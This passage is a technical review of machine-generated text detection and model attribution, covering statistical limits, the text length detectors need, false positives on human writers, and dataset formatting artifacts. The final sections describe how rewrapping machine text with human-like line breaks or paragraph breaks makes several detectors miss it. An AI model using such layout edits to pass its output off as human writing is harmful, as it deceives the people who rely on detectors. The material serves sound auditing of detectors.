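The AUC is practically 1 at 10,000 tokens if there are no differences between authors, but levels off near 0.92 if there are, however long the text. More text gives a more precise measurement of how an author writes, but someone who writes like a machine will still measure like one. In this example, 16% of human authors have averages closer to the typical machine than to the typical person. Given enough text, a detector with its threshold halfway between the classes would always flag these authors and never flag the other 84%.

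This weakens the argument for collecting more samples. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that might be a bot, where a detector can read many posts. But one person may have written all the posts on a human account, in which case they are not independent samples of human writing in general. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption of a single "monolithic" human distribution unrealistic. It directs this criticism at Sadasivan and colleagues, but the criticism also applies to Chakraborty and colleagues' argument.

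Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, calculates how such variation could affect false positives at a university. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a model that the TV between each student's writing and the model's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, because its detection and false positive rates can differ by no more than the TV. These students alone would bring the university's average false positive rate to at least 7.5%. No detector that catches 80% of machine essays could avoid this, even if models stopped improving. The figures are illustrative, as Garland stresses, because nobody has measured how many students write this way.

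There is some evidence that certain groups' writing overlaps with LLM text. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as LLM-generated. The essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable. A later detector, built for a standardised graduate admissions test, showed no such bias, so the overlap depends on what a detector measures as well as on who is writing.

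The 0.92 ceiling also applies only to this one score. A detector that combined four independent scores, each with the same ceiling, could reach 0.998, though features of style are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. The ceiling also rises if machine texts vary less than human ones, as Davey and colleagues' comparison suggests. If only the human averages varied, the same detector would level off at 0.98, and one that flagged only texts very close to the machine average could do better. A clean split between books is therefore quite possible, but only if human and machine authors barely overlap on the features the detector uses, which length alone cannot guarantee.

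### Neighbouring tokens share evidence

The calculation also assumed that each token contributes new evidence. But a stock phrase contains several predictable tokens in a row, and a technical passage contains several surprising ones. After the first few tokens of such a run, the rest add less evidence than the same number of unrelated tokens would.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) corrects for this by converting a text's length into an equivalent number of independent tokens. In the paper's simulation, each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one, and the correlation fades with distance. A long text therefore counts as (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 54%, of its actual length. In the example above, without differences between authors, 1,000 tokens would count as about 540, and the AUC would be 0.95 instead of 0.99.

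They also give a formula for the length a detector needs. To catch 80% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, the number of tokens must be at least

(1/r) × ((1.645 × s₀ + 0.842 × s₁)/g)²

Here g is the gap between the average machine and human token scores, s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of human and machine token scores, and r is the fraction of the length that counts as independent. With g = 0.1 and s₀ = s₁ = 1, the required length is about 620 tokens if the tokens are independent (r = 1) and about 1,150 if r = 0.54.

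If the dependence between tokens fades within a few words or sentences, a clean split just takes more text. But an author's habits affect every token in a text. In the table, differences between authors produce a correlation of only 0.0025 between any two tokens of the same text, which is enough to keep the AUC from rising above 0.92.

A detector can sometimes deal with dependence between tokens directly. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes a test of whether a particular model wrote a text, using that model's own probabilities. At each token, the model's entropy is the average surprise expected if the model is the author. The test subtracts this from the actual surprise and averages the differences over the text. If the model did write the text, the differences cancel out, however strongly each token depends on earlier ones. Radvand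 and colleagues prove that both error rates then fall exponentially with length, provided the alternative source differs enough from the model. The test would still misclassify a person whose writing happened to match the model's.

### How much text do real detectors need?

Janga and Zhan cut encyclopedia articles, news, product reviews and machine-written texts to six lengths. They set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two related models, detected 11% of machine texts at 10 tokens, 22% at 50, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200.

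If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these results imply a difference of 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations per token at every length, close to the 0.1 in the worked example. This consistency across lengths suggests that the evidence grew with the square root of length. The results don't rule out a ceiling, since 200 tokens is too short for modest differences between authors to have much effect.

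A simpler detector, based on the average log-probability of the tokens, caught 36% at 200 tokens. From this, Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. Their own measurements give reason to doubt the estimate, because the scores narrowed less with length than they would have if the tokens were independent. When the texts became 20 times longer, the standard deviation of the human scores fell from 1.37 to 0.42 instead of 0.31, and that of the machine scores fell from 1.15 to 0.46 instead of 0.26.

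Dependence over long stretches of text could explain this, but so could lasting differences between texts. If lasting differences are the only cause, and the gap between the classes stays as it was at 200 tokens, the detector would never catch more than about half of machine texts at this false positive rate. The data did contain such differences. At 50 tokens, the same threshold flagged 13.2% of human encyclopedia texts but only 0.8% of human news. At 200 tokens, the detector caught 61% of a Llama model's texts and 11.5% of a Mistral model's.

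Detectors trained on one kind of text need much less of it. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia entries of about ten sentences with machine-written descriptions of the same subjects. The best classifier used the frequencies of words, grammatical forms and short sequences of them, and separated the entries from GPT-4's text with up to 98% accuracy, although the samples averaged under 250 tokens. In the worked example's terms, that is a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations per token. Combining many features probably helped, as did the common style of encyclopedia entries, so the result may not carry over to more varied writing.

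*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports even faster separation on scientific text. Three detectors, retrained for each length, had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87 at 25 characters and 0.997 to 1.000 at 400 characters, or roughly 65 words. The AUCs at 25 characters are surprisingly high, because small differences can hardly add up over about four words. The texts in this dataset may therefore contain a few very obvious cues, such as typical openings.

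The tests by Radvand and colleagues also needed little text, though they had the advantage of access to the candidate model's probabilities. With the false positive rate held at 1% or less, the detection rate for news articles and stories typically came within two percentage points of its 150-token level after 20 to 30 tokens. Wikipedia passages took 50 to 100 tokens, because people and models continue factual text in similar ways. Even with 300-token texts, the method caught only 72% of the Wikipedia-style passages written by Qwen, one of the three models.

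In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. In the worked example, doubling the text would raise an AUC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text probably contributed to the gain.

Other studies confirm that shorter texts are harder to classify. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to as few as 50, and every detector got worse. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly.

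Part of the trouble with short texts comes from using a threshold chosen for long ones. Scores vary more on short texts, so more human texts fall on the wrong side of the threshold. When Janga and Zhan applied the 200-token threshold for Binoculars to 10-token texts, the false positive rate rose to 29%. The log-probability detector instead flagged only 1% of human texts but missed more machine ones, because the first few words of any text are hard to predict and so look human. A detector for Kazakh in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-word human excerpts at its standard threshold, even after training on shorter texts. A threshold set for that length cut the rate to 1.3%, and the detector still caught 67% of machine excerpts. A suitable threshold controls false accusations, but short texts still contain less evidence of who wrote them.

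### The distributions nobody knows

The limits on AUC and error rates are exact for any two given distributions, but nobody knows the distributions of human and machine writing, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each one. As Schnell points out, neither kind of writing has a single distribution. Human writing varies with the writer, subject and occasion, and machine writing varies with the model, prompt and settings. The TV between one collection of essays and one model's answers may therefore be quite different from the TV between another pair.

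A perfect test result does not prove that the TV is 1. Schnell notes that detection can rule out all error only if no text could come from both sources. A model that samples from its full list of tokens gives some probability, however small, to anything a person might write, so its TV from human writing is always below 1. The overlap may still be far too small to show up in a test.

In book-length texts, the noise from individual tokens should be small, so the most important unknown is how much authors differ on the features a detector uses. Measuring this requires long texts by many people and models. More chapters by the same few novelists would help measure those novelists' writing more precisely, but would provide almost no information about whether another novelist's writing resembles a model's on those features.

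## Is it easier to spot a machine than to say which machine?

Spotting a machine is usually easier than saying which one, because two assistants from one company often write more like each other than like any person, and only attribution has to tell them apart. But attribution starts from a known list of candidates, and anyone with access to them can generate as many samples as they like. A detector has to judge writing by people who were not in its training data and by models developed after it was trained.

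### The closest pair sets the error rate

Suppose a method gives each text a single score, and the scores of texts from any one source form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Model A's average is 3 units from the human average, and model B's is 0.5 units further in the same direction. The method puts its threshold halfway between the averages of the two sources it is comparing. It misclassifies a text whose score is more than half the gap from its source's average, toward the other source. Half the gap is 1.5 units for people and A, but only 0.25 units for A and B. The error rate is therefore about 7% for people versus A and 40% for A versus B, where guessing would give 50%.

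If the method gets sixteen times as much text and the tokens are independent, the standard deviation falls to a quarter and the averages stay the same. The error rate for people versus A drops to about one in a billion, while for A versus B it is still 16%. Because the gap between A and B is one sixth as wide as the gap between people and A, the method needs 36 times as much text to separate A from B with the same error rate.

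Even that may not be enough, because a model's habits vary somewhat with the prompt. If the underlying averages of its texts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the error rate for telling A from B levels off near 11% as the texts get longer. The same variation has almost no effect on telling people from A, because the gap between them is much wider.

A longer list of candidate models is more likely to include two that write alike. Eight models form 28 pairs, and one very similar pair is enough to keep the error rate up. As texts get longer, confusions between the other models disappear first, so the remaining errors are increasingly between the two most similar models. Detection doesn't have this problem, because mistaking one model for another doesn't count as an error.

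If "human" is one of the options in attribution, the same method can detect machine text with no more errors on the same texts. Replacing every model's name in its answers with "machine" removes the confusions between models and adds no new errors. Attribution can therefore be the easier task only if its options leave out "human", or if the two tasks use different texts or methods.

### Scores with different numbers of options

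A random guess among equally common options is right half the time when there are two and 12.5% of the time when there are eight, and the same applies to macro-F1. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) gives a random-guessing score of 0.125 for seven models and a human class of equal size. The best methods in the paper reached 0.93 across 18 languages, which is much more impressive than the same score would be with two options.

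Scores from tests with different numbers of options can be compared by working out how much of the distance between chance and perfect accuracy each one covers. An accuracy of 81% with eight options covers 78% of that distance, while 72% with two options covers only 44%. This correction is rough, because more options also mean more ways to be wrong. If a method confuses any pair of models 3% of the time, it is right 97% of the time with two candidates. With eight, each text has seven possible wrong answers, which together could cause errors up to 21% of the time. Accuracy could therefore fall to 79% even though no pair had become harder to tell apart.

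Small changes in the list of candidate models can mislead for the same reason. In *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a macro-F1 of 0.956 on a standard attribution test with six models, and 0.952 when four newer models rewrote news articles in one prescribed persona. They take this as a sign that the persona hardly mattered. But the second test had fewer models to confuse and used different texts, so the persona could have hurt attribution more than the scores suggest.

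### Eight families and their close relatives

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how similarity affects attribution. The researchers collected answers to 799 prompts, including requests for explanations, advice and stories. The main test included one candidate model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT.

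The classifier was a logistic regression that used four kinds of evidence: layout and punctuation, measures of grammar and vocabulary, the frequencies of words and short runs of characters, and an embedding of the whole answer. All the answers to a given prompt went into either the training data or the test data, so no test prompt appeared in training. The classifier named the right model 81.4% of the time, where chance was 12.5%. The experiment included no human texts, so it measures only attribution.

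Modarres and colleagues then tested pairs of related models, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was between 61% and 72% for the six possible pairs of four Llama models. The hardest pair, at 61%, was the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which are about as hard to separate as models A and B in the example before the extra text. Accuracy varied widely in other families: 62% for two sizes of Qwen3, 79% for GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two releases of Mistral Small.

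In distillation, a "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model, but it doesn't necessarily end up writing like its teacher. Modarres and colleagues compared three such pairs, and accuracy in telling student from teacher was 75% for Llama, 78% for Gemma and 99.6% for Mistral. All three pairs were easier to separate than any two of the four Llama models.

The finest comparison used two models, Llama and Qwen, adapted to mathematics problems with LoRA, a method that adds a small adjustment to a model's weights. Varying the strength of this adjustment gave a series of versions from the original to the fully adapted model. Depending on the evidence used, a classifier could tell an adapted Llama from the original 58–60% of the time on average, and an adapted Qwen 68–70% of the time. Neighbouring versions were much harder to separate, at 51–53% for Llama and 55–57% for Qwen. It is therefore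 always possible to make attribution harder by adding a slightly altered copy of a model already on the list of candidates.

Modarres and colleagues removed or rewrote parts of each answer, then retrained and retested the classifier to see what it was picking up.

| Change to the answers | Accuracy with eight families |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut, formatting removed | 71.9% |
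| The same, with capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis also removed | 67.0% |
| Whole answer paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of everything above | 55.9% |

Headings, bullet points and punctuation clearly helped the classifier, but most of the evidence was elsewhere. After the full stripping, its accuracy fell from 52% to 26% when it used only layout and punctuation, and from 80% to 68% when it used only the frequencies of words and character sequences.

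The 55.9% in the last row is perhaps the most surprising figure, because a single model, GPT-4o mini, had reworded all the answers. Its instructions were to keep every claim and example and the broad organisation, so the classifier may be relying partly on which points each original model made and in what order. With only 50 words of these paraphrased and stripped answers, its accuracy fell to 22–27%.

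Accuracy also depended on how much freedom the prompt allowed. On prompts from a source missing from the training data, the classifier was right 95% of the time for arguments and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations. Accuracy fell to 36% for rewriting a given passage and 39% for combining a set of notes. In those two tasks, much of the wording and structure comes from the prompt, which leaves less room for each model's habits.

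### Both tasks on the same texts

Several studies have run detection and attribution on the same dataset, which removes most other differences between the tasks. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an eleven-team competition that used *New York Times* articles and machine-written counterparts by six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Task A was to detect the machine texts, and Task B was to identify which model wrote each one, so "human" was not a possible answer in Task B.

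The winning team combined several fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and scored 1.0000 in detection and 0.9531 in attribution. All eleven teams scored lower in attribution, but the drop varied widely, and good detection did not guarantee good attribution. One team went from 0.988 to 0.455, while another with weaker detection went from 0.803 to 0.570.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Task A used an average of F1 scores weighted by class size and Task B used macro-F1. With six classes of equal size, guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.17. The weighted score can also be high for a poor detector when most texts are machine-written. If every article came with one version by each model, a program that always answered "machine" would score 0.79 in Task A, where the two weakest teams scored 0.80 and 0.75. Neither effect comes close to explaining the fall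 from 0.988 to 0.455.

Detecting machine text was also easier than identifying its source in an earlier competition for Russian. According to *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (2022), the best entries reached an accuracy of 83% when deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and 65% when choosing among several possible sources.

*OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) compares about 41,000 news articles that *HuffPost* published between 2012 and 2022 with articles that seven open models wrote for the same headlines. The best method, a network trained to place texts by the same author close together, scored 0.999 in detection and 0.997 in attribution, where the eight options were the seven models and people.

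Their confusion matrix shows that this method made 111 attribution errors on 33,051 texts. Only four confused human text with machine text. More than half, 64, were between Mistral and NeuralChat, a model built on Mistral, as the closest-pair argument predicts.

The models had written these articles at a temperature of almost zero, which makes their output as repetitive as possible. When La Cava and Tagarelli also tested the method on articles written at a temperature of 1, the detection score fell to 0.974 and the attribution score to 0.838. Attribution errors rose to 5,118, of which 661 confused people with machines. The most common error, made 1,164 times, was still crediting Mistral with an article by NeuralChat.

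Simple probability scores did far worse at attribution. A detector based on the average log-probability of the tokens scored 0.981 in detection but 0.299 in attribution. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on three other datasets, where no simple probability score exceeded 0.44 in attribution with seven options. Their method, which combines many features of style with a language model's representation of the text, scored between 0.945 and 0.966 in attribution and above 0.99 in detection on news. A single number can place most machine texts on one side of most human texts, but different models will often have similar averages. Separating them takes several features, because two models whose texts are equally predictable can still differ in grammar or vocabulary.

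That 0.981 also overstates how well the log-probability detector separated human from machine text. The test had seven machine texts for every human one, and its F1 score counted only the machine class, so a program that always answered "machine" would have scored 0.93. The published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about a fifth of the human articles as machine-written. Another detector, based on entropy, scored 0.937 while flagging about 96% of them. Part of the gap between detection and attribution in this benchmark therefore comes from the scoring.

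*Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trains one network both to detect machine text and to identify which model wrote it. The network has a shared part that reads the text and a separate output layer for each task. On student essays, it scored 99.8% in detection and 96.0% in attribution. On MULTITuDE, a collection of news articles with eight models, it scored 96.3% and 73.4%.

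The errors on MULTITuDE again tended to involve related models. Two versions of the network often mistook text by Alpaca for text by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose output Alpaca's developers had used as training data. They also mistook text by a large OPT model for text by a small one. Rao and colleagues later dropped some of the most easily confused models and kept five. Two ordinary classifiers, trained for attribution but not detection, had scored about 70% on the eight models and now scored 91% on English text. Choosing among fewer models is easier, but random guessing improves far less than that when the number falls from eight to five.

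The table puts the main results side by side. All scores are forms of F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study and texts | Models on the list | Detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, best team | 6 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Roy and colleagues, team with the widest gap | 6 | 0.916 | 0.187 |
| La Cava and Tagarelli, best method | 7 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| The same method, temperature of 1 | 7 | 0.974 | 0.838 |
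| La Cava and Tagarelli, average log-probability | 7 | 0.981 | 0.299 |
| Rao and colleagues, essays | 6 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Rao and colleagues, MULTITuDE | 8 | 0.963 | 0.734 |
| Rao and colleagues, scientific abstracts | 6 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The scientific abstracts are an exception. Detection and attribution tied at 98.4%, and when Rao and colleagues trained the network to give more weight to attribution, it scored 99.0% in attribution and 97.8% in detection. On Reddit posts from the same benchmark, it scored 99.3% in detection and 94.7% in attribution, so the list of models can't be the whole explanation. The strict conventions of an abstract may make human and machine writing more alike, but the experiment did not test this.

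### What attribution has in its favour

In all these experiments, the human texts in the test came from the same source as those in the training data, such as one newspaper or one set of student essays. This makes detection easier than it is in real use, where the author may be anyone.

Attribution depends much less on luck of this kind, because an investigator can ask every candidate for more text. Work by Modarres and colleagues suggests how much this can help. They averaged the embeddings of eight models' answers to the same prompt, then subtracted that average from each answer's embedding to capture how it differed from the others. With embeddings as the only evidence, this raised accuracy from 66% to 84% overall and from 30% to 49% on the difficult rewriting tasks.

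Modarres and colleagues used this only as a diagnostic, because someone with a single suspicious text usually doesn't have the other models' answers. But an investigator who knew the prompt and had access to the candidate models could do something similar. Detection has no equivalent, because nobody can collect an answer from every person who might have written the text.

Extending the earlier example shows how detection might become the harder task. Suppose people differ from one another, with personal averages that have a standard deviation of 0.9 around the human average. Suppose also that every text is a hundred times longer, which shrinks the scatter from individual tokens to 0.1. The error rate for telling A from B falls to 0.6%. But a detector with its threshold halfway between people and A still flags about 5% of human texts, because some people's personal averages are on A's side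 of the threshold, and longer texts don't change that.

### Is detection really a verification problem?

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* that researchers have misunderstood the task. They draw on the study of human authorship, which distinguishes attribution from *verification*. Verification means deciding whether a disputed text is similar enough to a known author's samples to have the same source. It is a *one-class* problem because it requires a good description of only one author, with all other writers left as an open-ended group.

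Most detectors, they argue, treat detection as attribution with two authors, "human" and "machine". This works only as long as machine text lies well outside the normal range of human writing. In their example, a language model writes exactly like a person. A classifier could still learn to distinguish the model from one particular human author, A. But if a second person, B, submits a text, the classifier has to attribute it to either A or the model. If it picks the model, B is falsely accused.

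Adding B's writing to the training data can tighten the boundary around the model, but a third person's writing may then be misclassified, and the same can happen after each new person is added. Bevendorff and colleagues think the field is repeating this process when it builds ever larger collections of human and machine text. They think detectors should concentrate on describing machine text closely and be free to give no answer when the evidence is weak.

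Their experiments show the problem on a small scale. They trained simple word-frequency classifiers, each to tell human news articles from those of one model family. On new articles from the same dataset, the classifiers missed at most 7% of texts from the model family they were trained on and wrongly flagged at most 5% of human texts. On a mixture of other datasets, all but one wrongly flagged 10–20% of human texts. The classifiers also missed machine text, as only the one trained on OpenAI's o1 could recognise o1's articles.

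The detector Binoculars kept its false positive rate close to zero on every dataset but failed to recognise o1's text as machine-written. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that this is a success of a sort. Binoculars relies on the predictions of a model called Falcon, so it may be an effective test for text that resembles Falcon's, which o1's text does not.

In the extended example, moving the threshold from the midpoint to just 0.5 units from model A reduces the false positive rate from 5% to 0.3%, and the detector still catches practically all of A's long texts. The detector now relies on a close description of A and few assumptions about people, much as Bevendorff and colleagues recommend. But it would miss nearly all the texts from a new model, C, that is 1 unit closer to the human average than A, whereas the midpoint threshold would catch nearly all of them.

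Verification is therefore less likely to wrongly flag people whose writing is unfamiliar, but more likely to miss unfamiliar models. One could build a separate verifier for each model, but the false positives would add up. If each of 100 verifiers wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, independently of the others, at least one would flag nearly 10% of human texts overall. A newly released model would still have no verifier. Detection can work as a one-class problem only if machine texts have something in common that a detector can model.

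Whether texts by different models resemble one another is an empirical question. Bevendorff and colleagues expect models to become more varied and more human, but acknowledge that models might instead converge on a "mean style" that no actual person has. The detection rates that Anand and colleagues measured for post-trained models suggest a shared style, at least among current assistants. Zeng and colleagues also found that drawing a boundary around machine text worked better than the ordinary method of separating two classes. This result supports the practical advice of Bevendorff and colleagues, but the boundary worked because texts by many different models were similar.

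The argument is least convincing when it claims that larger collections can only make human and machine text harder to separate. A larger collection does include more people who write like machines, so detectors may score lower on it. But a detector trained without those people's writing would have misjudged them anyway, and adding their writing to the training data can improve the detector.

Recent results also count against the idea that false accusations must keep spreading as more people are tested. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught nearly all the fully machine-written texts and falsely flagged only one of thousands of human texts. The word-frequency classifiers that Bevendorff and colleagues used were much weaker because they relied on only 800 words and ignored word order. Their high false positive rates on other datasets are therefore weak evidence about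 the best detectors of 2026. The newer results don't refute the thought experiment, because it concerns a model that writes exactly like a person, and the test included no such model.

### When each task is the harder one

Attribution is harder when the candidates include closely related models, and harder still when texts are short or the prompt dictates most of the content. The book experiment by Shetty and colleagues fits this pattern, since detection was perfect but attribution to a specific model was often wrong. If all the candidate models write very differently from people but two of them write very similarly to each other, perfect detection will require much less text than perfect attribution.

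Detecting machine text is harder than identifying the model when the candidate models are few and distinct but the possible human authors are not well known. Suppose an editor knows that an article came from either Mistral NeMo or the student model distilled from it. The classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained was right about such pairs more than 99% of the time. But it can't tell the editor whether an unknown contributor used a model, because it was not trained on human writing and can only output the name of a model. A detector could help, but its error rate would depend on how closely the contributor's writing resembles the human writing in its training data, and on whether its developers had encountered a similar model.

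Attribution loses its advantage when the list of candidates may be incomplete. The method must then separate closely related models and also recognise text by people and models it has no samples of. Modarres and colleagues and Lu and colleagues tested only closed lists, so their high scores do not apply to this harder task.

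## Can the way texts were prepared pass for a difference in authorship?

Yes, it can. Before a text reaches a detector, someone has to download it, extract it from a file or web page, trim it and store it. If human and machine texts go through different steps, they can end up with different line breaks, spacing or lengths, and a detector may learn those differences instead of anything about the writing. In some widely used collections of scientific text, such differences separate human from machine texts almost perfectly.

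### A classifier that ignores the words

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) audited ten sets of English scientific texts from six public resources. Three sets contain abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and three contain peer reviews. These six come from the M4 collection and two detection competitions that built on it, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025. The other four are paper introductions from IDMGSP, computer science and physics abstracts from GPABench2, and computer science abstracts from CHEAT. In all ten, the models wrote from a title or prompt instead of rewording a human text.

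A logistic regression trained on 27 surface features of each text had a macro-F1 that ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. The features include text length, average word and sentence length, how often words repeat, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals and line breaks. They don't record which words a text contains, so the classifier can't use its subject or vocabulary.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then *normalised* the texts by replacing every line break and run of spaces with a single space, and turning curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones. The table shows the surface test's results before and after normalising. It also gives the AUC of the four features that normalising removes, and the macro-F1 of a separate classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs.

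| Texts | Surface test | After normalising | Four formatting features (AUC) | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4 abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025 abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024 peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025 peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
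| IDMGSP introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2 computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2 physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the four formatting features are nearly enough on their own to tell LLM-generated text from human writing, and normalising lowers the surface test's score by 0.20 to 0.27. On the other seven sets, normalising makes almost no difference.

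The surface test also beat three real detectors on the arXiv abstracts: a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. The last two need no training on labelled texts. The highest score among the three was 0.868. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also say that the surface test matches or exceeds the winners of the two competitions, but that comparison is loose because the competitions covered other kinds of text too. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the competitions' test sets included many subjects and models that were missing from the training data.

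### How the line breaks got there

The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source. Their median line is 76 characters long, which fits the old convention of wrapping text at 80 columns. The machine abstracts came straight from the models as unwrapped text, with a median line of about 480 characters. At those lengths, a 1,200-character abstract takes 16 lines if a person wrote it and three if a model did.

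Double spaces were an even simpler clue. Every human abstract in M4 and SemEval-2024 contains at least one, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. A program that labels an abstract human whenever it finds a double space is therefore 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 abstracts.

The fault spread because each competition reused human texts from the previous release. By COLING-2025 the double spaces were mostly gone, appearing in 4.3% of human and 6.8% of machine abstracts. But 90.6% of the human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones. With equal numbers of each, a program that checked only for a line break would be right about 82% of the time.

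Other researchers had already found signs of the problem. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to a verdict, to examine a detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained on arXiv texts. Punctuation and whitespace were among the most important features. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the number of paragraphs was one of the two most influential features on the COLING-2025 data. The program counted any text between line breaks as a paragraph, so an abstract wrapped into 16 lines counted as 16 paragraphs. The feature was probably measuring line wrapping, at least in part.

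### Clean formatting, different vocabulary

GPABench2 and CHEAT don't have this fault. The four formatting features do little better than guessing on them, yet the vocabulary classifier scores at least 0.992. The surface test also does well, mainly because the human and machine abstracts differ in average word length. Reformatting can't remove that difference, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard it as a real difference in style.

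That seems right, though the difference may be specific to ChatGPT, which wrote all the machine abstracts in both resources. It is also hard to tell what a detector has learned from the words. *CHEAT* (2023), which introduced the dataset, applied SHAP to a successful detector and linked ChatGPT's abstracts to word fragments such as "tunv" and "gran", which don't match any obvious habit of style.

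People and models also used different vocabulary in the arXiv abstracts, since the vocabulary classifier scored 0.88 to 0.92 on them without using line breaks or spacing. Telling the abstracts apart by vocabulary was moderately hard, and the formatting differences made the task look trivial.

### Rewrapping a text without changing a word

A cue in the data doesn't prove that detectors use it. To test whether they do, Voznyuk and Grabovoy used what they call *format counterfactuals*, which change the layout of a machine text and keep its words. The procedure has six steps:

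1. Measure the layout of the human texts in a set: the lengths of their lines, how often two spaces follow a sentence, and how often curly quotes and long dashes appear. Do the same for the machine texts.
2. Take a machine text and normalise it, which removes its original layout.
3. Give it the human layout by adding line breaks, double spaces, quotes and dashes in line with the human measurements.
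4. Check that all the letters and digits are still the same and in the same order.
5. Make another copy with the typical machine layout. This is the placebo, an edit of the same kind that should not make the text look more human.
6. Among the machine texts that the detector originally got right, find the share that the human layout turns into "human" verdicts, and subtract the share that the placebo does.

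They applied this to 500 machine texts from each set, using three public detectors, none of them trained on these sets. The most sensitive was a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the human layout reversed 42–58% of this detector's correct verdicts, after subtracting the placebo's effect.

This detector had caught only 32–44% of the machine abstracts, so the reversals amount to about 14–21% of all the machine abstracts. The texts that a weak detector gets right may also be those whose layout already looked most machine-like, which would exaggerate the effect. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, the average fall in the detector's machine score over all 500 texts, again minus the placebo. It was 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the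 share of correct decisions reversed, but that range matches the average fall in score. The reversal rates in the results are higher.

OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text was less sensitive, and its score fell by an average of 0.12 to 0.14. The third detector, RADAR, was trained against a model that paraphrases text to escape detection. The human layout hardly changed RADAR's average score, although it reversed 5–18% of RADAR's correct verdicts on the arXiv abstracts. That discrepancy is a good reason to trust the average more than the reversal rate.

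The cue is reversed in the IDMGSP introductions, because 24% of the machine texts contain line breaks and none of the human texts do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, applying the machine layout should reverse more of its correct verdicts than applying the human layout. The machine layout reversed 41.8% of them and the human layout 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same layout, the two edits had about the same effect. These results are hard to explain unless the detector responds to layout.

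When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the line wraps from human texts, to match the layout of the machine texts, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct verdicts. Removing line wraps therefore rarely caused a human text to be classified as machine-written, although adding them could help a machine text pass as human.

### Formatting effects in a broader benchmark

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a much wider range of text. It tested 12 detectors on texts by 11 models in eight categories, including news, poetry and recipes, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of human texts. One of its edits, which added a paragraph break at half of the boundaries between sentences, reduced the share of machine texts that the HC3 detector caught from 44.8% to 5.2%. Nine of the other eleven detectors changed by less than three percentage points, while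 Binoculars and LLMDet each lost about eight.

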